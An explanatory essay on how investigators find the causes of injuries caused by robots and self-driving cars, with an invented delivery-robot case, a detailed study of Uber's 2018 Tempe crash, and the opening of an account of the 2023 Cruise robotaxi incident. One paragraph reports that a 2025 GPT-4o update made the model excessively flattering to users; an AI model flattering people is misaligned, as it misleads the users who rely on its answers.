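# Investigating AI systems that cause physical harm: how the cause is found and how to tell whether someone directed it

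## What an investigation has to establish

When a self-driving car, a robot or another automated machine injures someone, investigators work out what the machine did, what caused it, and whether a person made it do harm. Much of their evidence is digital, such as sensor recordings, software logs, and lists of settings and who changed them. They also use video, damage and witnesses, as in any accident investigation. Their methods come largely from spaceflight, aviation, heavy industry and medicine. An *incident* is an event in which a system caused or contributed to harm, and a *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts near misses as incidents, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)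 uses the word only for events in which harm occurred.

In an invented case, a delivery robot is travelling at walking speed along a wet pavement at dusk in November when a woman steps out of a pharmacy into its path. The robot brakes when she is thirty centimetres away and knocks her down, breaking her wrist. Its records show that the software detected an object ahead two seconds before contact and gave it a confidence score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot brakes only for objects that score 0.6 or more, and the woman's score reached that figure too late. Nine days earlier, someone had raised the threshold from 0.4, with the note "too many false stops", using the login of a contractor who had left the company in August. Dust also covered part of the front camera.

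An investigator has to establish what happened and when; why it happened; whether anyone directed it, in the sense of setting out to make the robot hit people; and who should be held responsible for the injury to the woman's wrist. The stale login makes sabotage a real possibility, though a colleague in a hurry may have borrowed it. If the contractor came back to do harm, he is an *outside actor*, meaning a person or group, including a former insider, that makes a system do harm without the authority to direct it. *Attribution* is identifying who was behind a deliberate act.

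### Causes, and where to stop looking for them

The *proximate cause* is the last event before the harm, which for the robot is the late braking. A *contributing factor* is a condition that made the harm more likely or worse but was not enough to cause it. The wet pavement is one, because on a dry surface the robot would still have hit the woman, but more slowly. A *root cause* is an underlying condition that, if corrected, would prevent the same kind of harm from recurring. Investigators will have to look for it in the company, because nothing in the robot's memory is a root cause.

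Investigators use a *counterfactual test*, which asks whether the harm would have happened had one factor been different. NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003), a training presentation, has the analyst list every event, condition and failed safeguard that might have mattered, including the doubtful ones, and then strike out each item whose correction would not have prevented the outcome. The raised threshold stays on the list because, with a threshold of 0.4, the robot would have braked for a score of 0.5 with two seconds to spare. The dust also stays, because when the engineers repeat the approach with a clean camera, the score is 0.8, which is above even the raised threshold. The pavement is struck out, or kept on the chart in a dotted box as a contributing factor. If the accident destroyed the evidence that would settle an item, NASA lets the analyst keep it as a "probable" cause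 as long as more evidence supports it than contradicts it.

The test can miss causes when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the accident. Suppose the robot's brake cable had also snapped that afternoon. Restoring the old threshold alone would not have stopped the robot, because the cable was broken, and mending the cable alone would not have stopped it in time, because the software would still have ordered the brakes on too late. An analyst who tested the faults one at a time would rule out both, although together they account for the whole accident. Testing the faults in combination as well solves this, but it becomes laborious when there are many.

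Investigators find root causes by repeatedly asking why each remaining cause came about. Someone raised the threshold because false stops made deliveries late and the company pays its operations staff a bonus for punctuality. Nobody noticed the effect because the checks on new settings do not include a pedestrian at dusk. The company's manual tells technicians to wipe every camera each morning, but the camera was dusty because one technician looks after sixty robots. Safety specialists call this the gap between work as imagined and work as done, and an article in the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019), a journal of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, lists it among the reasons why accidents recur. The contractor's login still worked because nobody had the job of closing old accounts. The open account is a cause only if the contractor, or a thief with his password, made the change. If a colleague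 with a valid login of his own borrowed the contractor's for convenience, the threshold would have been raised anyway. So the causal analysis depends partly on who made the change.

An investigation normally finds several root causes for one accident. In one of NASA's worked examples, liquid nitrogen leaks from a pipe and damages equipment underneath. One branch of the analysis ends at a maintenance procedure that nobody had budgeted for, another at a shortage of quality inspectors, and another at a schedule so crowded that staff had no time to put the equipment away.

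The number of causes an investigation finds also depends on where the analyst stops. NASA gives three stopping points: the organisational factors that control the system, a problem that NASA or its contractors cannot correct, and the end of the data. The second is sensible for an agency that wants to correct its own problems, but it means that two honest analysts with different employers will stop in different places. The robot's manufacturer traces the accident to the customer's cleaning rota, which it does not control, and stops. The delivery company traces it to a product that lets anyone with a login switch off most of its safety behaviour. The city might ask why it allows such machines on a narrow pavement after dark.

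Some safety researchers conclude that the idea of a single root cause is a mistake. Slides on accident analysis from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, call the choice of one root cause arbitrary and credit John Carroll with the phrase "root cause seduction" for the wish to find one anyway. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* objects on practical grounds that believing in one root cause offers an illusion of control, and that the organisation fixes symptoms and has the same accident again. These objections go a little too far as a case against the concept. Investigators still want to find root causes in NASA's sense, which allows for more than one, and the trouble starts when they accept the first one they find and stop looking.

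### Families of method

The oldest methods arrange events in a sequence and work backwards from the accident. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) begins with Heinrich's domino model of the 1930s, which pictures an accident as five falling dominoes: the worker's social background, a personal fault, an unsafe act, the accident and the injury. Removing one of the earlier dominoes prevents the injury. The "five whys" is an informal version in which the analyst asks "why?" about five times. Both methods are quick and easy to follow, but they miss causes that are not events. A bonus for punctuality, for example, has no obvious place in the sequence. Operators have nearly always done something shortly before an accident, so an analyst who wants to find a human error always can. In hospitals, this affects the remedies that investigators recommend.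 *It's time to step it up*, an article on healthcare investigations, cites a review by Kellogg and colleagues of 302 root cause analyses, in which most of the remedies were training, process changes and policy reinforcement, which specialists consider weak.

A fault tree starts from the harm and branches downwards into the combinations of failures that could produce it. At each fork the analyst states whether all the branches below must occur (an AND gate) or whether any one is enough (an OR gate). If two failures are independent and have probabilities *p* and *q*, an AND gate gives *pq* and an OR gate gives 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). For example, if a dusty camera and a badly chosen threshold each occur independently on one day in ten, they coincide on one day in a hundred. These formulas don't hold if a single overstretched team neglects both, because the failures then coincide far more often.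 Engineers probably developed the method at Bell Laboratories in 1962, according to Stanton, Salmon and colleagues in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*. They rate its methodological integrity highly but observe that methods of this type tend to search for faulty components and emphasise human error. The robot's camera, software and brakes may all have worked to specification. The fault lay in how their settings fitted together, and a tree of component failures has no natural branch for that.

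Layered-defence models start from the safeguards. In James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model of 1990, each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason separated *active failures*, close to the accident, from *latent conditions* deeper in the organisation, such as poor equipment design or gaps in training. This distinction improved on the domino model because one latent condition can produce many different errors at the front line, and repairing it removes them all. The natural remedy under Reason's model, though, is to add another safeguard, and Wong and Pawlicki give two reasons to distrust that remedy. When a backup works, people rarely notice that the main safeguard has failed, so it continues to deteriorate. Two safeguards may also fail from the same cause. For example, a second camera on the robot, an inch from the first, collects the same dust.

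Systems models treat safety as a problem of control rather than tracing a line of events. The best known is Nancy Leveson's STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, 2004), which has an associated investigation technique called CAST. The analyst draws a diagram of everyone who controls the system at each level, from the software up to the regulator, with instructions going down and feedback coming up. Each controller needs a suitable goal, the power to act, an accurate picture of the system, and a way to observe its state. The delivery company's operations manager wants no collisions and can ground the fleet at any time. But she believes that the robots stop for everybody, and she receives reports only of collisions, not of late braking that happened to prevent one. This arrangement can lead to an injury even if no component fails. Jens Rasmussen, an earlier systems theorist,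 observed that organisations drift towards the edge of safety in this way, as each person saves a little effort or money and nobody sees the combined effect.

Because a systems analysis is broad, it takes time and expertise, and it can end in a long list of influences with little indication of which mattered most. The result may also depend on who does the analysis. Stanton and colleagues applied eight methods to one accident, the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. They recommended AcciMap, Rasmussen's chart that places decisions and events on levels from government down to equipment, over seven other methods, one of which Stanton had co-authored. But AcciMap has no standard list of categories for causes, and Stanton and colleagues accept that different analysts might not produce the same chart. Their ratings of the methods' practicality were also their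 own judgement.

None of these methods prompts the analyst to ask whether someone caused the harm deliberately. NASA advises considering people, hardware, software, policy, procedures and the environment. A saboteur could go under "people", but the people in NASA's examples are untrained, busy or too few. A deliberate change to a threshold leaves the same entry in the robot's records as a careless one. An analyst who traces the cause back to the punctuality bonus has a complete explanation, and so no reason to check the login.

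### Four inquiries into one accident

The woman's broken wrist could lead to four separate proceedings. They may share evidence but have different aims and require different degrees of certainty.

| Inquiry | What it has to settle | Degree of certainty | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | What happened, its probable cause or causes, and how to prevent a repeat | No courtroom standard; investigators state what the evidence makes probable | A report and recommendations |
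| Regulator's defect inquiry | Whether a product has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety | An agency's own finding; in a US court, more likely than not | A recall, meaning the manufacturer's formal correction of the defect, which may be only a software update |
| Criminal case | Whether a particular person committed a defined offence, with the state of mind that the offence requires | Beyond reasonable doubt | Conviction and punishment |
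| Civil suit | Whether someone owes the injured person compensation | More likely than not | Damages |

Each party needs to establish different things about the raised threshold. A safety investigator wants to know how it got past the company's checks. A regulator wants to know how many robots run with it and how often they brake late, and can act on that pattern without knowing who raised the threshold. A prosecutor has to establish who raised it and what that person knew and intended. The woman's lawyer needs to show only that the company more probably than not failed in its duty of care. A jury may therefore acquit the contractor while a regulator orders every robot off the pavement, without the two decisions contradicting each other.

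The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a clear example of a safety body that keeps its work separate from decisions about legal liability, although it would be unlikely to investigate an injury as minor as a broken wrist. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), its investigations are "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties" and are not meant to determine the "rights, liabilities, or blame of any person or entity". The formal conclusion is one or more *probable causes*. (In American criminal law, "probable cause" means the grounds that police need for an arrest.) Other agencies may contribute facts but take no part in determining the probable cause. Under the U.S. Code, no part of a Board report on an accident may be used as evidence in a civil action for damages over it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes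 the Olympic Air case, in which a federal court in Washington State excluded the Board's report and the portions of an expert's declaration that relied on it. eCFR's *Scope of permissible testimony* records a similar bar for the reports of the US Chemical Safety Board.

Investigators avoid assigning blame for two reasons. First, people speak more freely when they are not at risk. The technician who skipped the cameras knows best why she did it, and she will explain it more openly to somebody who cannot get her fired. The NTSB's rules similarly protect some volunteered safety information from disclosure where publication might discourage people from offering it. Second, looking for someone to blame makes the analysis worse, because the search tends to stop at the person closest to the accident. Wong and Pawlicki report that hospital analyses commonly stopped at a human error without asking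 what caused it. Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how far one could have foreseen an event, also makes the technician look negligent for a choice that had been harmless on every earlier morning.

The blameless approach does not extend to deliberate harm. The NTSB's investigations normally have priority over those of other federal agencies. But if the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, finds that the circumstances reasonably indicate an intentional criminal act, the NTSB gives up its priority to the Federal Bureau of Investigation. Suspicion of an outside actor therefore changes who leads the investigation and who gets to the evidence first, and someone has to form that suspicion early, when few facts are known.

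### Who benefited

"Who benefited?" is an old question in criminal inquiry, and investigators of automated systems have two distinct uses for it.

Benefit can suggest a motive for causing the harm. A rival delivery firm gains customers when a robot injures someone, a speculator who bet against the company's shares gains money, and a dismissed contractor may gain some satisfaction. Each is a reason to check whether the beneficiary had the access and skill to cause the harm. But benefit alone is weak evidence, because a fact favours sabotage over accident only to the extent that it is more likely under sabotage. The rival gains from the collision either way, so the ratio of the two likelihoods is 1 and the gain should not change anyone's estimate. If one such collision in a hundred is sabotage, the odds of sabotage are 1 to 99, and they stay the same after investigators learn that a rival profited.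 Now suppose records show that the login came from the contractor's home at three in the morning, and that such a trace is fifty times as likely if he meant harm as if he did not. The odds become 50 to 99, or about one chance in three. That justifies a serious inquiry but is far too low to convict. Lack of material benefit does not rule anyone out either, since a person may act on a grudge.

Benefit can also mean an interest in having the harm explained a particular way, whatever the true cause. The robot's manufacturer would prefer to blame the dusty camera, which is the customer's fault, and the delivery company would prefer to blame the manufacturer's software. Both might welcome evidence of a hacker, which would make a negligent firm look like a victim. Nearly every investigation involves people with this kind of interest, because the people who understand a machine best are usually those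 who built it or run it. The NTSB lets organisations take part in an investigation as "parties" if their employees, activities or products were involved and they can supply technical staff, but it restricts them. Party representatives may not be lawyers or act for claimants or insurers, and where practicable they should not have been directly involved in the accident. A company that reviews its own procedures after the accident must hand over the findings. Representatives sign a form accepting that no party may withhold relevant information from the NTSB and that a party can lose its status for prejudicial conduct.

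An explanation can be true even when it benefits the people who offer it. The camera really was dusty, and the manufacturer's engineers would be right to point it out. But because they have an interest in that explanation, investigators have reason to check it against evidence the manufacturer did not produce or select, such as the pharmacy's security video, the original sensor files rather than a summary, or a rerun of the approach by someone else. A statement that hurts the speaker's own interests deserves more credit. If the delivery company volunteers that nobody had cleaned the camera for a month, an investigator can probably believe it.

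### What learning makes harder

An engineer could read the robot's threshold in a settings file, but could not look up how the software arrived at its confidence score. Software that learns from examples stores what it has learned in millions or billions of numerical weights, and no line of code contains a rule such as "ignore people in dark coats". Investigators have to infer the rule from the system's behaviour. They can repeat the counterfactual test many times, changing one thing at a time (the coat, the light or the dust) and seeing how it affects the score.

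*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into three groups. The scheme is meant for software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, but it fits the robot well enough. *System factors* come from development, such as training pictures with few pedestrians at dusk. *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as the dust. *Cognitive errors* are breakdowns in how the system handles its inputs, such as scoring a woman as if she were a drifting leaf. These errors are closest to the harm but arise from the other two groups, so a report that ends with "the software misjudged the object" identifies little beyond the proximate cause.

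Even the developer may be able to offer only a hypothesis about why a model misbehaved. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering to users. This was not a physical accident, but it shows how hard it can be to establish a cause. Ezell and colleagues recount that the company could only suggest that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have caused the flattery. Testing that properly would require retraining the model without each change and without each combination of them, which for five changes means 32 versions, including the original.

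An AI system may not repeat the behaviour that caused the harm. The light or a sensor reading may differ slightly, and some systems use random numbers, so a robot that hit a woman may stop correctly in the laboratory. A clean rerun therefore proves little. If a fault appears in one approach out of a hundred, there is about a 37 per cent chance that a hundred reruns will miss it, and investigators need about 300 clean reruns to bring that chance below 5 per cent. A manufacturer that reports it could not reproduce the problem should be ready to say how many times it tried.

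A manufacturer that learns of an injury has good reason to correct the whole fleet within days, but doing so may erase the software version that caused the injury. Ezell and colleagues want developers and operators to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools a system used, and to give investigators access on request. Sidhu and colleagues add organisational information, such as the changes made after deployment, the safeguards in place and the approvals behind them. They also acknowledge that logs detailed enough to explain an accident contain a good deal of information about the people nearby. The delivery company would be right to restore the old threshold the same afternoon, but it should first copy the weights, the settings and the access records. If the update overwrites those records, nobody will be able to find out who used the contractor's login, or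 from where.

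## Uber's fatal test-car crash in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own *automated driving system*, software that does all the driving within a set area. The system was still in development, so an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Stanton and colleagues used this crash to compare their eight methods.

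Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and gave the NTSB the driving system's data and the video from the car's cameras. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and the agency's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds technical detail. In April 2026 the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed only one other completed investigation of a vehicle controlled by a driving system still in development, a low-speed shuttle in Las Vegas.

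### The last six seconds

Uber's software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", then predicted its path from a typical goal for that kind of object (a vehicle in a traffic lane normally continues along the lane) and from its previous positions, or tracking history. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated the object as new. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could project a path from their speed if it kept recognising them as pedestrians.

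The NTSB's investigators asked Uber for a playback of the sensor data and built this timeline from it:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; first detection, by radar |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary; first detection by lidar |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
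| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around is no longer possible, and braking suppression begins |
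| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; suppression ends and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, and the one position left could not show which way she was moving. When a label lasted for a moment, the software took her for a vehicle or a bicycle moving with the traffic in the lane next to the car's. The discarded positions were probably enough to show that she was crossing the road. She was about 10 feet from the median 5.6 seconds before impact. By 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 20 feet from the median, going by the NTSB's lane widths. At the same speed and direction, she would be a little over 40 feet from the median at impact, which is in the car's lane.

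The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second to check that the hazard was real and to give the operator a chance to take over. Uber had introduced this "action suppression" because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when there was no hazard. The system did not alert the operator when the second began. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within its braking limits, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if doing so would only soften a collision. The software instead sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and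 braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The car's speed falls at the end of the timeline because it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, not because it was responding to Herzberg. It was following a plan that the software had made 3.6 seconds before impact.

The data came from Uber, and the NTSB's working group on the car's automation consisted of one NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit and a senior adviser from Volvo. Investigators found the speeds and movements consistent with the Volvo's own recorders, but they had no second source for the labels and predicted paths. Still, this part of the record is so damaging to Uber that there is little reason to suspect the company of inventing it.

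Investigators could check Vasquez's account of what she was doing against several independent records. She told them that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to a tablet on which operators noted unusual events. The tablet's data showed that she had not used it for the last 19 minutes of the trip. Video from the inward-facing camera showed her putting a phone at the bottom of the centre console before the drive, and looking down towards that spot for 34 per cent of the time that the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final look began about six seconds before impact and lasted about five. The phone was out of the camera's view, but Tempe police obtained records from streaming companies showing that her account was playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m.

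### The fault tree

Nothing in the car had broken. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures and the NTSB found no mechanical fault, so a fault tree made only of failed components would be empty. A useful tree for this crash has to include design choices and human conduct. The NTSB did not draw one, but its findings fit this structure:

- The car hits Herzberg. All four of the following have to happen.
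  - Herzberg is in the car's lane when it arrives.
  - Uber's software does not stop the car in time. Both of these have to happen.
    - It recognises the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, because its label for her keeps changing, each change wipes out her earlier positions, and it has no provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk.
    - It then responds weakly, because it waits for a second and will not brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision.
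  - Volvo's emergency braking does not act, because it switches off automatically whenever Uber's system is driving.
  - Vasquez does not take over in time. She is looking down, there is no colleague beside her to notice, and the alert comes 0.2 seconds before impact.

Each of the last three branches leads back to decisions by Uber. The company had set the braking limits and arranged with Volvo for the emergency braking to switch off. In September and October 2017, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The second operator had noted unusual events on a laptop, and Uber reasoned that the new tablet made this simple enough for the driver. The change also let the company run more cars. Uber rarely reviewed the video of its operators. It had no safety division, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also did the safety manager's job.

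Uber's safeguards were not independent, so the AND gate at the top of the tree is less reassuring than it looks, even though it requires every safeguard to fail at once. Waiting one second and switching off Volvo's system were both tolerable only if an operator was ready to brake. For a pedestrian crossing where Herzberg did, the operator was in practice the only safeguard left. The operator was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving on that trip.

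### Testing each branch

**The pedestrian.** The collision would not have happened if Herzberg had used the crosswalk 380 feet to the north, so her choice passes the counterfactual test. Blood tests found methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicates impairment, and the NTSB thought this had possibly affected her perception and judgement. It could not tell whether she misjudged the car's speed or expected it to brake. But Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks and had not prepared its software for them. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators routinely met such pedestrians, and it used motorised dummies to imitate them when training operators on a closed course.

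Uber later simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. The new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, when she was about 290 feet away, and started braking in time to avoid her. This is good evidence that better software would have prevented the death, but poor evidence about which fault mattered most, because the simulation tested several changes together. These included keeping an object's tracking history when its label changed and allowing for people crossing anywhere. Uber also ran the simulation itself, on software it had revised with knowledge of this crash.

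Removing the one-second wait alone would have achieved little, because Uber also limited how fast braking could build, to 5 metres per second squared in each second. Over 1.2 seconds, braking under that limit would have taken about 8 mph off the car's speed, in addition to the slowing already under way for the turn. On a rough calculation, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 33 mph instead of 39. After the crash, Uber abolished the wait, let the software brake hard to soften a collision, and quadrupled the limit on how fast braking could build. It reported no increase in false alarms, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

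Uber's reason for the wait made some sense, and the NTSB accepted that a brief wait may be reasonable in a system that still makes many errors. Appicharla (2024), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, warns against outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. The NTSB's criticism does not depend on the outcome, because anyone could have seen beforehand that the wait, the decision not to soften a collision and the loss of Volvo's automatic braking removed protection in the same situations.

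Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its own emergency braking system switched on and no response from the driver. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. However, Volvo assumed that its sensors worked ideally, and it had a commercial interest in the result. The simulated speed was also close to the system's limit. The system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph, and the car was going very slightly faster than that when the simulated brakes came on. A closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, is therefore stronger evidence. It used the same model at the same speed, with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across the road, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

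Uber could not simply have left Volvo's system switched on that night. The two companies said that their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority. Both systems were running together when testing resumed nine months later. The realistic alternative in March 2018 was therefore to do this work before testing at 45 mph, or to keep other protection in place until it was done.

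**The operator.** Four nights after the crash, at the same hour, a police officer drove the Volvo slowly towards a colleague who was wearing dark clothes and holding a bicycle. He could see her from 637 feet. He was looking for her, so the test shows that Herzberg was visible, but not that a driver would have noticed her at that distance. To allow for this, the NTSB assumed that a driver coming out of the bend before the crash site would not notice her until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact and 243 feet away. It calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car. That deadline is conservative, because a full stop from 44 mph takes about 70 feet on that road and the car was still about 120 feet away two seconds before impact.

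The calculation assumes an attentive driver, however, and Vasquez was supervising a car that normally stopped by itself. Uber expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent. A careful supervisor might have waited for some of those seconds to see whether the car would react, but she would probably still have avoided or softened the impact. The NTSB reached the same conclusion about an attentive operator.

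**Supervision by the company.** Few people would stream a television show on duty with a colleague in the next seat, though no simulation can show what a second operator would have done, since that person might have been looking at the laptop. General Motors' Cruise was among the companies using two operators at the time (Fortune, 2019). Uber occasionally checked video of its operators, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it found 18 of them breaking the ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's video, and she received a performance reward in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB did not establish how she behaved on earlier shifts, so it is unclear whether regular checks would have caught her.

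Arizona required no application from companies that tested with a person in the car, and Uber had submitted none. No one can say whether a review would have prevented the crash, and the NTSB knew of no comprehensive study showing which state rules work. Pennsylvania's July 2018 guidance, which requires either a second operator or an operator with enhanced training for tests above 25 mph, suggests what a review might have covered. But Pennsylvania officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had influenced the guidance, so it is not a fair measure of what Arizona should have known.

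Fixing one fault would have changed nothing in the case of the robot's snapped brake cable. The Tempe crash needed several things to go wrong together, and correcting any one of three or four of them would probably have saved Herzberg. The counterfactual test identifies all of these as causes but doesn't single out one as *the* cause.

### The probable cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also attributed three contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside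 a crosswalk while impaired and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated testing.

This choice can be defended, because Vasquez's inattention was the failure of duty closest to the harm, and she was there because the system was a prototype that its makers expected to make mistakes. But the probable cause leaves out the software and its braking limits, which enter the contributing factors only through Uber's procedures for assessing risk, so someone who read only the first sentence would conclude that a driver had been careless.

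By contrast, the NTSB's six recommendations all went to organisations, where it found the root causes in NASA's sense of the term. Those that dealt with inattentive operators asked companies to plan for the problem and regulators to check the plans. The NTSB asked Uber to finish building a formal safety management system. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require safety reports from companies testing on public roads and to evaluate them. These reports were voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB also asked Arizona to require applications for testing and have experts review them, and asked the national association of motor vehicle administrators to urge the other states to do the same.

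### One conviction

The criminal inquiry ended with one conviction. In March 2019, the chief prosecutor of Yavapai County wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). Her office gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, 2023). If she completes probation, the felony could become a misdemeanour (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Arizona State Law Journal).

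These outcomes do not contradict the NTSB's findings, since a poor safety culture is not an offence in itself and Polk cleared Uber eight months before the NTSB published its conclusions about the company.

This case resembles a pattern that Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls the *moral crumple zone*. When an automated system fails, the human closest to it takes the blame despite having had only limited control. The technology and the company behind it come out relatively undamaged. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a collision to protect the people inside.

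Uber left one person to catch every mistake of a system that usually worked. The research the NTSB reviewed shows consistently that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and that they get worse as the machine improves because failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had removed the second operator from the car, seldom reviewed the video of its operators and gave her no useful warning. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether she or anyone else could reasonably be expected to respond instantly.

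But she did not need to respond instantly. She had two to four seconds, a clear view and a working brake, which gave her far more control than Elish's idea supposes. Uber had forbidden phone use and trained her for three weeks. The NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, but complacency explains drifting attention better than it explains streaming a television show. According to the streaming records, the show was playing about three minutes before the car reached a public road. Her earlier uneventful trips may have persuaded her that this was safe, but she still chose to do it in a two-ton vehicle on a street with people in it.

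The conviction was therefore defensible, and Elish's idea applies better to the lack of charges against Uber than to the prosecution of Vasquez. Vasquez's fault does not make Uber's decisions harmless. No court compared their fault. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019), so no civil jury divided the fault between Uber and Vasquez, as one later did between a Tesla's driver and its maker.

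### Who gained from each explanation

Nobody seems to have looked for an outside actor in Tempe, and there was little reason to. Uber acknowledged that it had chosen every setting that contributed to the death, and it could explain each choice. An unexplained change made under a stale login would be a different situation. Benefit matters here in its second sense, as an interest in how others explain the harm.

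An account centred on a distracted operator suited Uber best. It also suited Arizona's government, which had let companies test almost without conditions, and other developers who wanted to continue. Shepardson and Somerville (2019), in *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*, noted that Polk's decision removed one potential problem while Uber's executives faced a long list of federal investigations. The account was also largely true, and streaming records and tablet data supported it, as well as Uber's camera.

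NTSB investigators visited the crash site at the same hour and found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to see her. The car's video made the street look much darker than it was, and Polk's office also doubted its accuracy, according to Quartz's *Uber found not criminally liable in last year’s self-driving car death*. Because Herzberg is visible for only about two seconds before impact, the video had seemed to show that she appeared too suddenly for anyone to react. That explanation suited both Uber and Vasquez, who told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere".

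Volvo gained from the finding that its own braking system would have prevented the death, which is why Thatcham's test matters. Uber wanted to resume testing, so it gained from showing that its new software would have stopped the car. Any account that stressed the car's design could have helped Vasquez's defence.

The prosecutors also had a possible conflict of interest to manage. Polk had the case only because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign and passed the case on to avoid a conflict. After clearing the company, she sent the case back on the grounds that the conflict no longer existed, and the Maricopa office prosecuted the operator, Vasquez. This was reasonable on paper, since Uber was no longer a suspect. But Vasquez's obvious defence was that Uber had put her in an impossible job, and the Maricopa office now had to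 answer that defence after stepping aside earlier because of its ties to Uber.

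## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and threw her in front of a robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody on board, so there was no operator like Vasquez who could have braked or been blamed for the crash.

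The fullest account is in two reports that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger services. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told officials and journalists about it.

### Two harms, seconds apart

The woman had started to cross against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her to its right. Police judged the Nissan's driver "most at fault" and cited the driver for failing to yield and leaving the scene. They also cited the woman.

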